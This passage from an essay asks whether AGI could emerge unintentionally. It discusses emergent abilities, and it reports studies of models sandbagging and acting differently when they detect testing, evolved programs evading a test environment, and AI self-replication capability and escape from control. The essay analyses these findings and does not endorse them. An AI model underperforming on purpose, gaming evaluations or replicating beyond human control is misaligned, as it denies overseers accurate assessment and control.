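Learning from examples in the prompt is the best-known ability that language models acquired this way. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies the French for it, without any change to its parameters. OpenAI's researchers had seen hints of this ability in an earlier model, and with GPT-3 they tested whether a much larger model would have more of it. The ability was therefore not a complete surprise by 2020, but training on text had produced the procedure for learning from examples, and no one had written it.

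Later evidence separates the effects of scale and intent more clearly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, includes an experiment on political persuasion. Researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, then measured how far people's opinions shifted after talking to them. The larger models were more persuasive although nobody had trained them to persuade, so an ability can arise as a by-product. But training models specifically for persuasion had more effect than making them larger, and small models trained this way could rival much bigger ones.

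Training can also have side effects far from the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The training changed the model's behavior but did not give it a new ability, so the result is only indirect evidence about intelligence. It does show that the purpose of a training run can be a poor predictor of its effects.

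Several leading AI companies have said they want to build AGI. If one of them succeeds, the result will be intentional even if nobody planned its individual abilities. Unintended AGI would have to come from a developer with a narrower goal, such as a company trying to make a good programming assistant. That is possible if programming well enough requires most of what people can do. But the company would have a commercial reason to stop once the assistant was good enough to sell, so competition would have to push it to keep improving the assistant.

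### Whether anyone would notice

Developers usually predict what a larger model will do by extending trends from smaller ones. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that this fails for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which they called emergent abilities. Arithmetic is a typical example. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, whereas the 175-billion-parameter version got about four in five.

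Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way people score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and counts as correct only if every symbol is right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each symbol | Complete answers correct |
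|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column shows steady improvement, but the second column alone makes the model seem unable to do the task until it suddenly can. Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

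Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues proposed a third explanation. They trained many small networks of each size, differing only in their random starting values. At some sizes, a few of these networks learned the task well and the rest hardly learned it. The proportion that succeeded changed gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump.

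These explanations have similar consequences for a developer who wants advance warning. The developer can use a smooth score to anticipate only the abilities that someone has thought to measure. If success depends partly on the random starting values, a small trial run may not show what the full run will do.

Even a model that developers have tested may be able to do more than the tests show, because other people's software can bring out capabilities it already has. The UK AI Security Institute compared models in a minimal set-up with models running inside the best available agent software, which gives them tools and organises their work. On SWE-bench, the set of software problems used with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent software raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent in late 2024, when the difference was largest.

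A search can also produce candidates that do worse in tests than elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Avida, the system of self-copying programs. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to prevent mutations that made programs reproduce faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. Reproduction in the main population sped up anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs. These programs were tiny and had no concept of a test. They survived because Ofria's procedure removed only the mutants that reproduced faster in the test environment.

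Language models can deliberately underperform when told to. The institute used an automated monitor to look for unprompted cases in more than 2,700 records of its own tests, and found no model that reasoned openly about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, models wrote that they were being tested and behaved differently. The institute acknowledges that the monitor might miss subtler cases.

A company could therefore quite plausibly have AGI for weeks or months after training ends before discovering what the model can do. A much longer delay is harder to imagine, because AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a system sold to millions of customers would soon be used for most of them. People might still disagree about whether to call it AGI, as they already do with the newest models, but they would have noticed its abilities.

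### With no maker at all

In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He listed this as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence.

Evolution gives this idea hardly any support. Natural selection requires a population whose members differ and reproduce, and there is only one internet, so selection cannot favor networks that process information better. The internet has grown enormously since 1993, but engineers have selected its parts for delivering data reliably, which does not require the whole network to think. Vinge included the users, which makes an intelligent network more plausible because the users are already intelligent.

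Programs that copy themselves are a better candidate, since they can form a population. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), examines what would happen if the components and learning rules of AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control, as it did on a small scale in Tierra.

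They think current methods are moving towards the second scenario, and their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents have offspring, and none of these agents reproduces outside the experiment.

Boudry had already developed the distinction with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, which compares the development of AI to domestication. According to the abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. Only AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without supervision, would compete in a fully Darwinian way. Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be very dangerous.

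Whether a system could sustain itself in the wild depends partly on abilities that can be measured. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the tasks that replication would involve. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. These two models did better at the early stages of replication than at the later ones.

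These results are for separate tasks, and real replication would require a series of successes without detection. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but its estimate is already somewhat old. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that stronger models now complete simplified versions of the whole process and that small models may be only months behind.

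Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite two studies as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves, in one case without an explicit instruction to do so. But they add that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Evolution also requires inherited differences that affect how many copies survive, and each copy must on average produce more than one lasting successor, or the population dies out before selection can change it much.

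### What a feral population would select for

If such a population established itself, its fitness function would be survival and copying. Whether that would favour general intelligence is a separate question from whether the population would be harmful. Müller and colleagues mostly discuss harm, and they regard AGI as an arbitrary threshold. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they use the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects despite having no intelligence.

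The example gives good reason to worry about simple replicators, but it counts against the idea that replication leads to intelligence. Viruses succeed by being small and quick to copy, as did the two-instruction programs that took over Coreworld. If AI systems had to run on whatever hardware they could find, smaller models would fit on more machines, so selection might well favour models that were less capable but easier to copy.

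However, Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways of escaping control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Ofria's programs are a small example of this. Unlike antibiotics, human defenders are intelligent and keep changing their methods, so selection for evading them over long periods might favor flexible problem-solving.

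Boudry expects such a contest to resemble the one between computer viruses and security software, which neither side has permanently won after decades. The comparison has limits, because people write most new viruses, and a language model can adapt to circumstances in ways that a virus can't. Still, the pressure on viruses to evade detection has favored disguise and speed much more than anything like general ability.

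Blind selection would also be slow. Under the speed limit discussed earlier, removing half of each generation adds at most one bit of information. If a population doubled every three days, a century would contain about 12,000 generations and add at most 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. A large model can take up a terabyte, so selection among random changes could adjust a few settings in that time but could not build a mind.

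However, the changes might not be random. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolving AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design. A capable model could then write better versions of itself, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the limit on selection would matter much less. But this improvement would depend on an ability to design software that a company had already trained into the population's ancestors.

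The same is true of a scenario that may be closer. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, considers agents that run on an existing language model and whose character is contained in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes. Copying the files is enough to copy the agent. Selection would favor changes to the files that help the agents spread, but only "within boundaries set by the capability levels of the underlying model". Such a population could become better at surviving without becoming more intelligent than the model it used. If that model were already AGI, people would have created the intelligence, and only its spread would have happened without a designer.

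### Most lineages never evolved it

Natural history suggests a more general objection to inadvertent creation. Undirected evolution produced human-level intelligence in one lineage and failed to produce it in nearly all the others. Bacteria have evolved for more than three billion years without developing it. Nematodes have not developed it either, although they have had as much time as our own ancestors since the two lineages separated, and far more individuals and generations. On Cotra's estimate, nematodes account for most of the computation that nervous systems have ever performed, so more undirected search of the same kind would mostly produce similarly simple animals.

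The observation selection effect doesn't remove this evidence. Any observers would find that general intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they wouldn't necessarily find that so many other lineages had failed to evolve it. If survival generally rewarded general intelligence, several lineages should have come close to it, but crows, elephants and octopuses seem to have stopped well short.

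The rarity is harder to quantify. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, one of about 6,500 mammal species, and one of several million animal species. These ratios differ by a factor of around a million, and none of them counts independent trials, because related species share most of their evolutionary history. But whichever ratio one uses, an undirected process that produced a wide variety of successful programs would most likely produce none with human-level intelligence.

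Intelligence may be rare because it is hard to evolve even when selection favours it, or because selection seldom favours it. The second reason clearly applies to most animals. A nematode capable of abstract reasoning would leave no more offspring than its neighbours. The fact that nematodes did not evolve intelligence is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone selected for it. Similarly, citrate use in Lenski's bacteria was easier to obtain by selecting for it directly.

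Developers select for abilities much more closely related to general intelligence than survival is. They train models to write programs, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about law and medicine, and they discard the versions that do badly. By the breeders' formula, if general intelligence had a correlation of 0.001 with survival and 0.5 with a developer's tests, equally strong selection on the tests would raise it 500 times as fast. The real correlations are unknown, but language models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so selection on a few tests probably favours something fairly general.

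This is a convincing reply to the objection from rarity, but it makes the creation of AGI less inadvertent. It applies fully to developers who intend to build AGI but don't understand the result. It doesn't support the idea of AGI with no maker, because a feral population would again be selected for survival. Müller and colleagues combine the two cases when they warn that systems bred for cognitive ability could escape their breeders. In that scenario, deliberate selection produces the intelligence before control is lost. Boudry doubts that greater intelligence leads to loss of control. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. However, a chess program has no abilities outside chess that it could use to escape.

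AGI created without intent would fall somewhere between blind evolution and deliberate design. Boudry argues that selection by many people is still not blind, citing medieval crops and dog breeds, which came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of breeders. These examples also show that such selection can have a result that none of the breeders planned. Charles Darwin called this unconscious selection. People who only wanted good dogs kept their best ones and bred from them, which changed the breed over generations.

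Companies could produce AGI in a similar way if one team improved a model's programming, another its legal reasoning and a third its ability to plan, each for its own customers. This search would be much shorter than nature's, since every team would select for an ability that AGI needs. Each team would notice its own improvements because it would measure them. Companies would be most likely to overlook how much the model could do with all these abilities combined, if no team had the job of testing that.
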